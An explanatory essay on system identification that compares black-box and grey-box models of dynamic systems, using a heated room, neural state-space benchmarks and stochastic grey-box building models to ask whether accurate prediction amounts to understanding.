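# Black-box and grey-box models of dynamic systems, and whether prediction amounts to understanding

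## What it means to build a model from a system's inputs and outputs

System identification is the part of control engineering that builds mathematical models of dynamic systems from measurements of their inputs and outputs. A system is dynamic when its present behaviour depends on its past. For example, a room's temperature depends on how cold the room was an hour ago as well as on what the heater is doing now. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh named the field in 1956. Companies use its methods daily, mostly to predict or control a system's behaviour.

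The models differ in how much prior knowledge goes into them. A black-box model has a structure that the engineer chose for its flexibility, and the numbers in it are not meant to stand for anything physical. A grey-box model takes part of its structure from physics and leaves the data to settle the rest. Either may predict very well. Whether predicting well amounts to understanding is a further question, and there is a tempting argument that it does, with a practical conclusion attached:

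1. A controller that keeps a system well under control contains a model of that system.
2. To contain an accurate predictive model of a system is to understand the system.
3. That understanding is available to the people who oversee the system.

If all three premises hold, good control is evidence that the people in charge know, or could readily find out, why their system behaves as it does. The first premise is a claim in control theory that can be tested by proof and counterexample. The second belongs to the philosophy of science. The third depends on how people learn information from equipment. All three depend on the meaning of "model", which engineers define fairly exactly.

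### A room, a heater and a thermometer

Engineers use the word "plant" for the system they are modelling. If the plant is a heated room, its input is the heating power P, in kilowatts, which someone can set, and its output is the indoor temperature T, which a thermometer records. The outdoor temperature T_out is a disturbance because it also affects the room but nobody sets it. It is a measured disturbance, while sunshine through the window and visitors' body heat are unmeasured ones.

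A simple heat balance for the room is

C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + P

C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the room by one degree, and R is the thermal resistance, the temperature difference needed to drive one kilowatt of heat out through the walls. If R is 5 K/kW and C is 4 kWh/K, their product, the time constant, is 20 hours. In that time, the room covers about 63% of the distance to its new temperature after a change in heating.

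The state of the plant is whatever one has to know about it now to work out, given the inputs to come, what it will do next. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained the idea with a pendulum in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Someone who records only the pendulum's angle finds that the same angle can lead to different next values. Adding the mass of the bob to the record does not help, but adding the angular velocity gives each state a single successor. Ashby concluded that a system, for the purposes of science, is a list of variables rather than the physical object, and that the experimenter's most common task is to vary the list until each state has only one successor. In the heat balance above, T alone is the state. In a real house it might not be enough. Two rooms with air at 20 °C, one with warm walls and one with cold, will cool at different rates, so the list then needs a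 wall temperature as well. Choosing the variables is therefore a substantial decision that the modeller makes before any fitting begins.

Instruments take readings at intervals, so a model for use with data usually steps from one reading to the next. If P and T_out stay constant for an hour, the room moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the temperature at which it would settle, which is T_out + RP. The fraction is 1 − e^(−1/20), or 0.049. Written out, this gives

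T[k+1] = aT[k] + bP[k] + cT_out[k]

with a = 0.951, b = 0.244 (R times the fraction) and c = 0.049, where k counts the hours.

### Choosing the numbers, and checking the choice

Suppose R and C are unknown and the only data are a week of hourly readings. In *Perspectives on System Identification*, the Swedish control engineer Lennart Ljung starts from a model class, which is a set of candidate models, and defines estimation as selecting one of them using the available information. When the candidates share a form and differ only in their parameter values, the set is a model structure. An example is the equation with a, b and c left unspecified.

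How does one select? A set of equations is not directly comparable to a building. Aguirre (2019), in *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification*, makes this point and draws the practical consequence, which is to have the model produce data of its own and compare data with data. The usual measure is the average squared difference between the recorded temperature and the model's forecast of it:

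V = (1/N) Σ (T[k] − forecast[k])²

N is the number of readings. Estimation means finding the a, b and c that make V smallest. When the forecast is for one step ahead and depends linearly on the unknown numbers, as it does here, the least-squares formula, which dates back to Gauss, gives the answer directly.

Aguirre warns that a black-box model will most likely miss features of the plant that do not show up in the data, and gives the example of a driver who slows down for a speed bump to avoid setting the suspension moving. A recording of that drive would contain little information about the suspension. An input can also change too fast for the plant to respond. In the heated room, switching the heater on and off every few minutes barely disturbs a temperature with a 20-hour time constant. If the heater never changes, its effect cannot be separated from the effects of everything else that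 stayed constant.

Even with good data, a close fit is weak evidence that a model is right. Ljung (2007), in *Some Aspects on Nonlinear System Identification*, repeats a saying that four parameters are enough to draw an elephant, and a fifth will make it wag its tail. In the limiting case, which Aguirre describes, a linear-in-the-parameters model with as many parameters as data points can almost always reproduce every point exactly, including the noise. Engineers therefore validate a model by testing it on data that were not used to estimate it.

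One can estimate in advance how much worse the fit to fresh data will be. For simple curve fitting with d parameters and N data points, Ljung gives a formula due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

expected error on fresh data ≈ (1 + d/N)/(1 − d/N) × error on the estimation data

both errors being mean squares. A week of hourly readings makes N = 168. With three parameters the factor is 1.04, so the fit is about as good as it looks. With sixty parameters it is 2.1.

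This formula reflects a trade-off between bias and variance that matters for the second premise. Ljung splits a model's expected squared error into these two parts. Bias is the gap between the true system and the average model the procedure would produce over many repetitions of the experiment. Variance is the scatter of individual estimates around that average, caused by noise. A more flexible structure usually has less bias, because its candidates are likely to include something close to the truth, but more variance, because it can fit the noise in more ways. Variance also falls in inverse proportion to the length of the record. The total error is typically smallest for a structure with some bias, even when the engineer could have chosen a richer one with none. Ljung's advice is to "not strive for the truth, but for reasonable approximations."

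Someone who only wants accurate predictions from a limited record will therefore often be right to choose a model structure known to be false. The available model that predicts best need not be the one that describes the system most truly. This does not refute the second premise, since a good approximation may still provide considerable understanding.

The trade-off also explains why prior knowledge is useful. If physics rules out some candidate models but keeps the good ones, variance falls and bias does not rise. Ljung recommends that modellers "shrink the model set as much as possible using physical (or other) insights", and says that control engineers call the resulting sets grey-box models. He adds that computing with them can be demanding and cumbersome. The benefit depends on the insight being correct, because a wrong law can rule out the good candidates and increase bias.

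### One step ahead, or the whole record

"Accurate prediction" can mean passing either of two very different tests. In one-step prediction, the model receives the measured temperature each hour and forecasts the next reading. In free-run simulation, it receives only the starting temperature and the record of inputs (for the room, the heating power and the weather), and uses its own earlier forecasts in place of later measurements. Ljung calls simulation the tougher test, and it is much tougher for a system that responds slowly.

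Suppose the room is in balance at 20 °C, with 3 kW of heating and 5 °C outside, and someone turns the heater down to 2 kW. The room then cools gradually towards 15 °C. A model that contains no physics and always forecasts that the next hourly reading will equal the last is wrong by 0.24 K in the first hour, and by less in every later hour. Over a winter in which the heating seldom changes by much, this model would score very well on one-step prediction, even though it ignores both the heater and the weather. In free run, where it works from its own forecasts instead of new readings, it stays at 20 °C, which is 3.2 K too high after 20 hours and eventually 5 K too high.

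One-hour forecasts can also fail to reveal instability. Suppose that noise in the record has pushed the estimate of a up from 0.951 to 1.01, with b and c shifted so that the model still balances at the right temperature. If the room is half a degree away from balance, the forecasts from the true and wrong values differ by 0.03 K, too little to show on a thermometer that reads in tenths of a degree. But when the faulty model runs on its own output, it multiplies the half degree by 1.01 every hour. After ten days it is more than 5 K from balance, while the real room settled long before. Aguirre explains that a model's own features barely show in a single step from a measured value but accumulate in simulation. For the room, the instability is predictable because any a above 1 makes the simulation diverge. Ljung notes that for nonlinear models it is generally very difficult to establish which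 parameter values keep the simulation stable.

Engineers still fit models to one-step errors because, with a structure like the room's, the problem has no false minima and a formula solves it. Minimising the free-run error requires a numerical search that can get stuck in a false minimum, although Aguirre reports that the resulting estimates are in many cases much more robust to noise. One-step fitting is therefore easier to compute, but it optimises the model for the weaker test. According to Aguirre, much of the standard advice on experiments and model structures is meant to make a model fitted this way more likely to behave properly in free run too.

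A claim that a model predicts accurately is incomplete unless it includes a prediction horizon. If the second premise referred to one-step prediction, the rule "same as last hour" would count as a fair understanding of heated rooms. Defenders of the premise must mean at least free-run simulation, and probably simulation under inputs unlike those in the record.

### Black boxes and white boxes

Engineers described devices only by their inputs and outputs before anyone called this a "black box" approach. In the 1920s, the circuit theorist Franz Breisig described a network with two pairs of terminals using only its voltage equations. The phrase "black box" became popular through radar research during the Second World War at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where engineers housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. At MIT in the same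 years, the mathematician Norbert Wiener was working on a predictor for anti-aircraft guns that treated an enemy pilot as a mechanism whose next move could be forecast statistically from his previous ones.

In the second edition (1961) of *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener grants that the usage of "black box" and "white box" is "not very well determined" and then proposes definitions. A black box is a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on the present and past of its input, and about whose structure we may have no information. A white box is an apparatus into which we have built the relation between input and output, following a definite structural plan. Wiener's terms therefore describe what somebody knows about a device, whereas present-day engineers apply them to models. A "white-box model" of a room, for example, is one that the modeller derives wholly from known laws and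 constants. This small shift causes some confusion, because a perfectly transparent equation can be a black-box model of something.

Ashby devoted a chapter of his 1956 book to black boxes. He imagined an experimenter who is given a sealed device of unknown origin, flips its switches and records what happens. Ashby held that everything the experimenter can learn about the device is a re-coding of that record of inputs and outputs. He also thought that all real objects are black boxes, even a bicycle, since nobody inspects the forces between its atoms.

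The philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge formalised black-box theory in 1963 and distinguished two tasks that are easily confused. Working out a known box's output from a known input normally has one answer, but working out what kind of box could have produced a given record normally has many. Claude Shannon had already shown this for electrical networks, where indefinitely many internal arrangements produce any given external behaviour. Similarly, a capacitor that receives a current and leaks through a resistor obeys the same equation as the heated room, with voltage in place of temperature and current in place of heating power. In suitable units, the two records would be identical. An accurate model of the record therefore fits both systems equally well, and the oldest difficulty for the second premise is that we need knowledge from outside the record to tell which one is in the box.

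### Ljung's palette

Most models that engineers use lie somewhere between white-box and black-box. Ljung arranges the nonlinear ones on a palette from white to black, an idea he credits to Ulla Salaneck. His *Approaches to Identification of Nonlinear Systems* covers the same shades more briefly.

| Shade | What the modeller supplies | What the data settle |
|---|---|---|
| White | All equations and constants, from first principles | Nothing |
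| Off-white | The physical equations | The values of some physical constants |
| Smoke-grey | A transformation of the measurements that simple physics suggests | A linear relation between the transformed signals |
| Steel-grey | The variable that marks the operating regime, such as an aircraft's speed or altitude | A simple local model for each regime |
| Slate-grey | A layout of simple blocks, or the bare idea that the plant switches between modes | The contents of the blocks, or the switching points together with the local models |
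| Black | A flexible family of functions, such as a neural network | Everything else |

A smoke-grey model may need very little physics. Ljung considers water warmed by an immersion heater, where the input is the voltage across the heater and the output is the water's temperature. A linear model from voltage to temperature will fail, because the heater's power warms the water and power is proportional to the square of the voltage. The modeller therefore squares the voltage before fitting a linear model. Ljung's rule is that such work should require only high-school physics and take no more than ten minutes. He calls the example trivial, but says that many attempts at identification have failed because modellers skipped this step.

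The darker greys are harder to tell apart, and Ljung concedes that the shade may be "in the eye of the beholder". One common layout puts a linear dynamic block first and a fixed nonlinear curve after it. If the plant has a sensor with a curved response, the layout reflects physical knowledge, and Ljung would call the model smoke-grey. But with enough linear outputs feeding the curve, the same layout can approximate a very wide range of systems, and a model chosen for that reason is a black box.

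Other authors draw the lines differently. Aguirre counts a problem as grey-box whenever the modeller uses any information besides the input and output record, such as steady-state data or a known symmetry, and notes that some writers keep the term for estimating the constants in an equation from first principles. There is also a wider disagreement about what the colours refer to. Boos, Mälzer and colleagues, in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, observe that the colours traditionally refer to where a model's knowledge comes from, but that the rise of machine learning has encouraged people to use them for transparency, meaning whether a person can follow how the model reaches its output. These two criteria can disagree. A large finite-element simulation, which divides a structure into many small pieces and applies known laws to each, comes entirely from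 physics but may be too complicated for anyone to follow. A decision tree comes from data but can be easy to read. Boos and colleagues propose calling the simulation "human-grey" and the decision tree "data-grey", and place models on a chart with complexity along one axis. The other axis is less satisfactory because it represents both reliance on theory over fitting and interpretability, and the decision tree scores low on the first and high on the second.

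The older definition, which classifies models by the source of their knowledge, is better for questions about understanding. If "grey" meant "easier to understand than black", grey-box models would be easier to understand by definition, so there would be no point in investigating whether they are.

### What makes the room's model black or grey

By that definition, the hourly equation of the heated room can be either a black-box or a grey-box model. If a, b and c are fitted as three free numbers, it is a black-box model, even though it is small and simple. The fit can then return a = 0.95 and c = 0.06. With these values, the model implies that an unheated room will settle at 24 °C when it is 20 °C outside, but at 0 °C when it is 0 °C outside, so the extra heat depends on where the Celsius scale puts its zero. Such a model might still predict quite well over a cold month with the heater always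 on.

Now take R and C as the unknowns instead. They determine all three coefficients:

a = e^(−1/(RC)), b = R(1 − a), c = 1 − a

Because the three coefficients depend on only two numbers, R and C, they cannot vary independently and must satisfy a + c = 1. Physically, this means that an unheated room as warm as the air outside stays at that temperature. Positive values of R and C also keep a between 0 and 1, which rules out the runaway model with a = 1.01. This is a minimal example of Ljung's shrinking of the model set, and it has the usual drawback that a constrained model is less able to compensate for effects it omits. If the sun tends to shine when the air is warm, a free c can absorb some of the solar heat missing from the heat balance. In the constrained model, that error distorts the estimates of R and C.

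The constraint and the physical interpretation can be used separately. An engineer can impose a + c = 1 on the least-squares fit without mentioning resistance or capacity (Aguirre gives the formula for fitting under equality constraints of this kind). The model is then grey in his broad sense, even though nobody has given its parameters a physical meaning. Another engineer can fit a, b and c without the constraint, divide b by 1 − a, and conclude that the walls have a resistance of 5 K/kW. This adds a physical interpretation to a black-box fit. Good predictions are not enough to show that the figure describes the walls, because some records do not determine the parameter at all. With clean data from a room that obeys the heat balance, both engineers will get a = 0.951, b = 0.244 and c = 0.049.

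## Black-box models, from linear regression to neural networks

With a, b and c left free, the room's hourly equation is a small ARX model. The name is short for "autoregressive with exogenous input", and it means that the next output is a weighted sum of past outputs and past inputs:

y[k] = a₁y[k−1] + … + aₙy[k−n] + b₁u[k−1] + … + bₙu[k−n] + e[k]

Here y is the output, u is the input and e is the part that the other terms don't explain. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues, 2026) writes this compactly as a list of past readings times a list of unknown weights, plus e. The weights enter linearly, so the least-squares formula still applies.

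One lag is no longer enough once the room's state includes a wall temperature. Suppose that the outdoor temperature is constant and that we measure every other temperature from it. A physical description might then be

air[k+1] = 0.6 air[k] + 0.3 wall[k] + 2P[k]
wall[k+1] = 0.1 air[k] + 0.8 wall[k]

The thermometer reads only the air. But two successive air readings, together with the heating, contain enough information to work out the wall temperature, and eliminating it from the equations leaves an ARX model with two lags:

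air[k] = 1.4 air[k−1] − 0.45 air[k−2] + 2P[k−1] − 1.6P[k−2]

This predicts exactly as well as the original pair, but it is much harder to interpret. The heat from two hours ago already shows in the reading from an hour ago. The factor of 1.4 exaggerates it, and the last coefficient, −1.6, removes the excess. Read on its own, that coefficient would wrongly suggest that heating the room two hours ago cools it now.

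### From lagged readings to hidden states

The original pair of equations is a linear state-space model. The general form is

x[k+1] = Ax[k] + Bu[k], y[k] = Cx[k]

where x is the list of states and A, B and C are matrices. (Some versions add a term Du[k] for inputs that act on the output at once.) For the room, the rows of A are (0.6, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.8), B is (2, 0), and C is (1, 0) because the thermometer reads the air and not the wall. In a black-box version every entry is a free parameter. Champneys, Beintema and colleagues (2024), in *Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks*, fitted their linear models this way.

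A nonlinear ARX model keeps the past readings and replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function F:

y[k] = F(y[k−1], …, y[k−n], u[k−1], …, u[k−n])

F can be a polynomial or a neural network. The simplest useful network computes several weighted sums of the readings, applies a fixed S-shaped function such as tanh to each, and adds up the results with further weights. Gaussian-process and other kernel methods instead search a very large space of functions with a built-in preference, usually for smooth ones, and produce a sum with one term per data point (Pillonetto, Aravkin and colleagues, *Deep networks for system identification*, 2023).

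A neural state-space model makes the corresponding change to the state equations:

x[k+1] = f(x[k], u[k]), y[k] = g(x[k])

with networks for f and g. Recurrent neural networks have this form, although they came from machine learning. One of the two standard designs, the gated recurrent unit or GRU, updates each of its states by

x[k+1] = s[k] x[k] + (1 − s[k]) c[k]

The room's hourly equation has the same shape, with a in place of s and the settling temperature in place of c. A GRU recomputes both s and c at every step from the current input and all the current states. The other standard design, long short-term memory (LSTM), has separate multipliers for how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new value to add. *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (De Carli, Previtali and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither design has consistently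 done better in benchmark comparisons.

Neural differential equations are the continuous-time counterparts of these models. The network computes the rate of change, dx/dt = f(x, u), and a numerical solver uses it to compute the state at the next reading, which is convenient when the readings are unevenly spaced.

Kumpati Narendra and Kannan Parthasarathy brought neural networks into the field in earnest in 1990, when they put them inside difference equations like the ones above, for both identification and control. Five years later Jonas Sjöberg and colleagues gave a unified account of nonlinear black boxes, in which networks, wavelets and several rival methods differ in which past readings they use and which family of basis functions they apply to them. Pillonetto, Ljung and colleagues extend the account to networks with many layers, though they still call the connection between deep learning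 and system identification "surprisingly vague".

Their survey also complicates the advice about counting parameters. Akaike's factor grows without limit as the number of parameters approaches the number of readings. Yet some networks fit their estimation data almost perfectly and still predict well on fresh data, and prediction may improve again as a network grows beyond a certain size. A neural network's size is therefore poor evidence of how well it will predict.

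### Why a good one-step fit can drift

Narendra and Parthasarathy called the one-step arrangement "series-parallel" and the free-run one "parallel". They recommended series-parallel for training because nobody could guarantee that the parallel arrangement would converge. Free run is riskier for a neural network than it was for the room model.

Write e[k] for the error in the value fed back to the model, d for the fresh error that the model makes at each step, and s for how strongly its forecast responds to a small change in that value. Then, roughly,

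e[k+1] = s e[k] + d

One-step fitting makes d small but puts no limit on s. With the room's s of 0.951, a steady one-step error of 0.05 K builds up to about 1 K, because the accumulated error approaches d/(1 − s). If s is above 1, the model's predictions diverge, as the room model's did at 1.01. An engineer can check a linear model once, because its s is the same everywhere. With several lags, s becomes a matrix and the check uses its eigenvalues. In a neural network, s changes with the operating point, so a model can be stable over most of its range and unstable in a small part of it.

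A second problem is that a free run can evaluate F at inputs where the fit did not constrain it. During one-step training, the past outputs that enter F come from the plant, so they always form a sequence that the plant can produce. In free run they come from the model, and once they are slightly wrong, they may form a sequence that no record contains.

Champneys and colleagues' results show how bad this can get. On the Wiener-Hammerstein benchmark, an electronic circuit with a saturating element between two linear filters, their neural ARX model had a root-mean-square error of 310 mV in free run, about seven times the 43.4 mV of a linear model. A network of the same kind that used only past inputs, with no output feedback, had an error of 24.8 mV. The two networks' training settings were not identical, but the comparison strongly suggests that feedback caused the larger error. On a positioning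 drive with friction, a Gaussian-process ARX model had an error of 1,690 mm, compared with 12.6 mm for the linear model, although the Gaussian process was trained on only the first 1,000 data points to limit computation.

One-step training does not always end like this. In *Tensor Network Kernel Machines*, Saiapin and Batselier (2026) fitted a nonlinear ARX model with a heavily compressed set of polynomial coefficients, and it stayed accurate through about 35,000 steps of free run on another circuit. But an engineer cannot tell in advance from a low one-step error whether a model will stay accurate in free run, so it is safer to train on the simulation itself.

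### Training a neural state-space model

De Carli and colleagues' work on the Wiener-Hammerstein circuit illustrates the process well. Their network combines the GRU and LSTM designs, but the steps would be much the same for any neural state-space model.

1. They chose six states, which is as many as the circuit's two third-order filters have between them.
2. They divided the estimation record of 100,000 samples, keeping the last 20,000 for validation. From the rest they cut overlapping windows of 250 samples, because simulating the whole record at every adjustment would be very inefficient.
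3. For each window they needed a starting state, which nobody can measure. A second small network, the encoder, calculates one from the 80 input and output readings just before the window. With a bad starting state, the training would blame the model's equations for errors that they did not cause.
4. From that state they ran the model through the window on the measured inputs alone.
5. They compared the simulated outputs with the recorded ones and averaged the squared differences.
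6. Using the chain rule, they worked backwards through the simulation to find how the error depended on each weight, and an algorithm called Adam moved all the weights, the encoder's included, a small step in the direction that reduced the error. Each step used a batch of 256 windows.
7. Every 50 passes through the data they tested the model on the validation samples. They kept the weights with the lowest validation error, which need not be the last ones.

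Gated designs help with step 6. In a simple recurrent network, the calculated effect of a weight on an error many steps later tends to shrink to nothing or grow enormously. The "keep a fraction of the old state" term in gated designs gives that effect a more direct path.

De Carli and colleagues first trained a GRU and an LSTM that shared many of their weights, then froze the weights and adjusted only the 24 numbers that determine how the two networks are blended. They did this from ten random starting points, each taking about 46 minutes on a workstation, and kept the run with the lowest validation error. The blend's free-run error on the test data was 3.50 mV, compared with 3.94 mV for the GRU and 3.71 mV for the LSTM. This is far from the best known result, since Champneys and colleagues list 0.241 mV for SUBNET, a neural state-space model that also uses an encoder.

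### The states have no fixed meaning

After such training, we generally cannot tell from the data what the six states are. A linear model is enough to show why.

Take any invertible matrix T and define new states z = Tx. Since x = T⁻¹z, the linear state-space equations become

z[k+1] = TAT⁻¹z[k] + TBu[k], y[k] = CT⁻¹z[k]

So the matrices (TAT⁻¹, TB, CT⁻¹) are another model of the same plant. A unit pulse of input produces the outputs CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. In the new model every T⁻¹ cancels with a T, so the outputs are the same, and no experiment on the inputs and outputs can distinguish the two models.

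For the room with walls, let z₁ be the sum of the air and wall temperatures and z₂ the air temperature minus the wall temperature. The new matrix has rows (0.9, −0.2) and (0, 0.5), the new B is (2, 2) and the new C is (0.5, 0.5). Start both models from rest and heat the room with 1 kW for one hour:

| Hours after the start | Air | Wall | z₁ | z₂ | Output of both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
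| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The two models differ even in which variables affect which. In the first, the air and the wall affect each other. In the second, z₂ halves every hour regardless of the value of z₁, so the influence runs only from z₂ to z₁. Someone who got the second model from a computer and tried to infer from it how the house works would mistake an effect of the choice of coordinates for a property of the house.

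The freedom is limited, because the two-state model has eight entries in A, B and C and T accounts for only four of them, so the record can still determine four numbers. Two of these are the eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.5, which are the same in every version and correspond to a slow response with a time constant of about 9.5 hours and a fast one of about 1.4 hours. The final warming of 8 K per kilowatt is also the same in every version. Requiring the first state to be the measured air temperature removes some of the freedom, but the second state can still be almost any mixture of the air and wall temperatures.

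For a nonlinear model, T gives way to any invertible function φ. With z = φ(x), the equations

z[k+1] = φ(f(φ⁻¹(z[k]), u[k])), y[k] = g(φ⁻¹(z[k]))

have the same input-output behaviour as the original, and φ can bend and stretch the states as well as mix them. A particular network design will not be able to reproduce every such version exactly. But one can always renumber the units, and in a GRU one can also reverse the sign of any state and correct the weights to match. That alone gives a six-state GRU 6! × 2⁶ = 46,080 settings of its weights with identical outputs, and the random starting point helps to decide which one the training finds.

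This makes the second premise harder to defend. Bunge argued that different plants can produce the same record. Here, even with one plant and one record, infinitely many equally accurate models describe the plant's inside differently. If a model's accuracy amounts to some understanding of the plant, that understanding must lie in what all these models share, unless we can use knowledge from outside the record to choose one.

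### How accurate are they?

The Silverbox is another electronic circuit, built to behave like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Its benchmark has 65,062 training samples. Saiapin and Batselier took most of the following free-run results from the benchmark's official website and added those of their own model. The results are root-mean-square errors in millivolts on two test signals of 21,688 and 32,000 samples.

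| Model | Test 1 (mV) | Test 3 (mV) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1–24 hours |
| Polynomial ARX | 0.505 | 0.455 | 1–60 minutes |
| Gaussian-process ARX | 0.418 | 0.373 | 1–60 minutes |
| Saiapin and Batselier's compressed polynomial ARX | 0.402 | 0.368 | 1–60 seconds |
| SUBNET | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1–4 days |

Champneys and colleagues' linear state-space model had errors of 6.96 and 6.58 mV on the same two signals. They already considered this a very good fit by eye, but the best black boxes have errors about one-twentieth as large. The ranking near the top of the table is less certain than it looks. Champneys and colleagues' own Gaussian-process model, fitted to just 1,000 samples, had errors of 0.301 and 0.259 mV, lower than SUBNET's and much lower than the website's figure for the same type of model. Differences of a tenth of a millivolt may reflect the implementation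 as much as the method.

In Saiapin and Batselier's comparison, the model with the lowest errors, 0.289 and 0.257 mV, joins linear dynamics to a nonlinear element in a feedback loop, the same layout as the circuit. In the remaining test, the signal grows beyond its training range. SUBNET's error rises to 1.4 mV, while a state-space model with cubic terms has an error of only 0.26 mV, which *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification* (2026) attributes to the match between those terms and the circuit's cubic spring. Both structures suit this circuit particularly well and might not suit another system.

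### The case for black boxes

The strongest argument for a black-box model is that, to begin, one needs only an input, an output and a record in which both cover the range of interest. Svedlund and colleagues point out that moving from a linear to a nonlinear ARX model in MATLAB's identification software requires changing a function name and choosing a function. Champneys and colleagues applied their ten methods to five systems, deliberately without tailoring them to any. On four of the five, the polynomial ARX model was close to the best published results, or at worst about a factor of two behind them. They suggest it as a first analysis for a new problem.

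Black-box models can be very quick to build. Saiapin and Batselier trained one on a laptop in under a tenth of a second, using 1,024 samples from a benchmark in which one water tank drains into another. In free run, it predicted the lower tank's level with an error of 0.347 V on the level sensor, compared with 0.588 V for Champneys and colleagues' linear state-space model. The upper tank sometimes overflows. A modeller working from physics would need an equation for the overflow, but a black-box model needs only training data that include it.

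Sometimes the physics of a system is unknown. *Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) mentions brain activity and chemical reactions as areas where researchers still struggle to work out how a system operates, and where even a rough nonlinear model can help isolate the dominant effects. It also notes that black-box models are harder to learn from than other kinds because they have so many terms.

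The advantage is much less clear where the physics is well known and easy to write down. De Carli and colleagues also tested their network on a small quadrotor drone, forecasting half a second of flight from the motor signals. At the end of the half second, the network's average error in orientation was lower than a first-principles model's (0.165 radians against 0.254), but its average error in position was higher (0.188 m against 0.127 m). They think this is most likely because the physical model calculates position by adding up velocity over time, a relation their network had to approximate from nine training flights.

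## Grey-box models, from known equations to hybrids with neural networks

A grey-box model of the quadrotor would have the relation between velocity and position built in, so the data would have to determine only what was unknown. Depending on the plant, the engineer may know every equation and lack only a few constants, or may know little more than that the plant conserves energy.

Shrinking the model set in this way reduces the amount of data we need. By Akaike's formula, the extra error on fresh data is roughly proportional to d/N, so a model with a third of the parameters needs about a third of the readings for the same extra error. The reduction can be much larger. If the outdoor temperature stays at exactly 0 °C while we record the heated room, the record contains no information about the black-box coefficient c, because c always multiplies zero. With a grey-box model, we can still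 estimate a from the way the room cools and then calculate c, because the heat balance requires c to equal 1 − a.

### Known equations with unknown constants

The most fully specified grey-box models have the form

dx/dt = f(x, u, θ), y = g(x, u, θ)

where the engineer knows f and g, and θ is a short list of constants. For the room, θ is R and C. Svedlund and colleagues give the example of a vehicle, whose air drag is proportional to the square of its speed. On a level road, ignoring other losses, Newton's law gives

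m dv/dt = F − kv²

with the mass m and the drag constant k unknown. This rules out every other relation between drag and speed, so driving steadily at one speed, with a known force, is enough to determine k. A black-box model needs data from every speed at which someone will use it.

Estimating a grey-box model resembles training a neural state-space model, but with a few constants to fit instead of thousands of weights. The search adjusts the constants to reduce the squared free-run error over the whole record. It can estimate an unmeasured starting state at the same time, so no encoder is needed. The search is worth repeating from several initial guesses.

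Standard software does most of this. MathWorks' *Linear and Nonlinear Grey-Box Modeling*, a guide to the company's MATLAB toolbox, describes how an engineer writes the equations in a file and can set bounds on each constant. We can fit the room model without a search. If we measure temperatures relative to the outdoor temperature, the hourly equation has just two free coefficients, a and b. Least squares finds them, and then R = b/(1 − a) and C = −1/(R ln a).

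### Adding noise to the equations

The room's heat balance leaves out the sunshine and the visitors. A fit to the free-run simulation has no place for them, so it can only blame the thermometer or distort R and C. Stochastic grey-box models provide a place for them by adding noise to the differential equation itself:

dT = [(T_out − T)/(RC) + P/C] dt + σ dω
y[k] = T[k] + e[k]

Here ω is a continuous random walk, σ sets the strength of the unmodelled disturbances, and e is the thermometer's error. Torsten Bohlin in Stockholm and Henrik Madsen's group in Denmark did much to develop these models. Bohlin's work on them includes *A case study of grey box identification* (1994).

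Engineers estimate the constants with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the state. The filter forecasts the next reading and calculates how uncertain the forecast is. When the reading arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. The likelihood of the whole record is the product of the probability densities of the actual readings under these forecasts, and a numerical search finds the values of R, C, σ and the thermometer error that maximise it.

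Both earlier tests of prediction are limiting cases of this method. If σ is zero and the starting temperature is known, the filter ignores the readings and its forecasts are a free-run simulation. If the thermometer is perfect, every forecast starts from the latest reading, as in one-step prediction. Between these limits, the data determine how much weight the readings get. The filter needs approximations when the equations are nonlinear. MathWorks' toolbox offers a disturbance term only for linear grey-box models.

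Bacher and Madsen (2011), in *Identifying suitable models for the heat dynamics of buildings*, applied the method to a single-storey building of 120 m² in Denmark. One of the simpler models they describe is

dT_i = [(T_e − T_i)/(R_ie C_i) + (P + A_w S)/C_i] dt + σ_i dω_i
dT_e = [(T_i − T_e)/(R_ie C_e) + (T_out − T_e)/(R_ea C_e)] dt + σ_e dω_e

T_i is the interior temperature, T_e is the temperature of the building's outer shell, S is the solar radiation and A_w is an effective window area. The two R's and two C's are thermal resistances and heat capacities. The sensors measure only T_i. In a black-box model, the second state could be almost any mixture of the two temperatures. Here the heater and the sun appear only in the equation for T_i, which would not be true if the second state were a mixture.

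Their data were five-minute averages over six days, during which a computer switched the heaters on and off in a pseudo-random sequence to bring out both fast and slow responses. They started with a model that had a single heat capacity for the whole building, then added parts such as the heaters, the furniture and the sensor. At each stage they tested whether the larger model made the data significantly more likely.

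The noise term can also help find mistakes in the physics. Kristensen, Madsen and Jørgensen demonstrated this in *Stochastic Grey-Box Modelling as a Tool…* (2003), with a simulated bioreactor in which microbes grow on a substrate while fresh feed flows in. They generated two batches of 101 samples from known equations, then fitted a model that wrongly took the growth rate to be constant. It simulated the second batch very badly. The estimated noise was significant in the equations for the microbes and the substrate, the only two that contain the growth rate, but not in the equation for the volume.

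They next let the growth rate vary as an extra state with its own noise, and all the significant noise then appeared in that state. The filter's estimates of the rate depended strongly on the substrate and not on the amount of microbes, in a way that suggested a standard law under which too much substrate slows growth. With that law in the model, none of the noise in the equations was significant and the simulation fitted much better. But Kristensen and colleagues had chosen the true law themselves, and on a real plant the right law may not be one the engineer recognises.

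### Semi-physical models

Semi-physical models are the smoke-grey ones on Ljung's palette, in which physics only suggests the signals for an ordinary regression. For his immersion heater, in surroundings at a constant temperature, the model could be

T[k+1] = aT[k] + bV[k]² + c

where V is the voltage. Least squares still gives the unknown numbers directly. Squaring the voltage rules out, among other things, any difference between the effects of +10 V and −10 V, and no data are needed to establish that.

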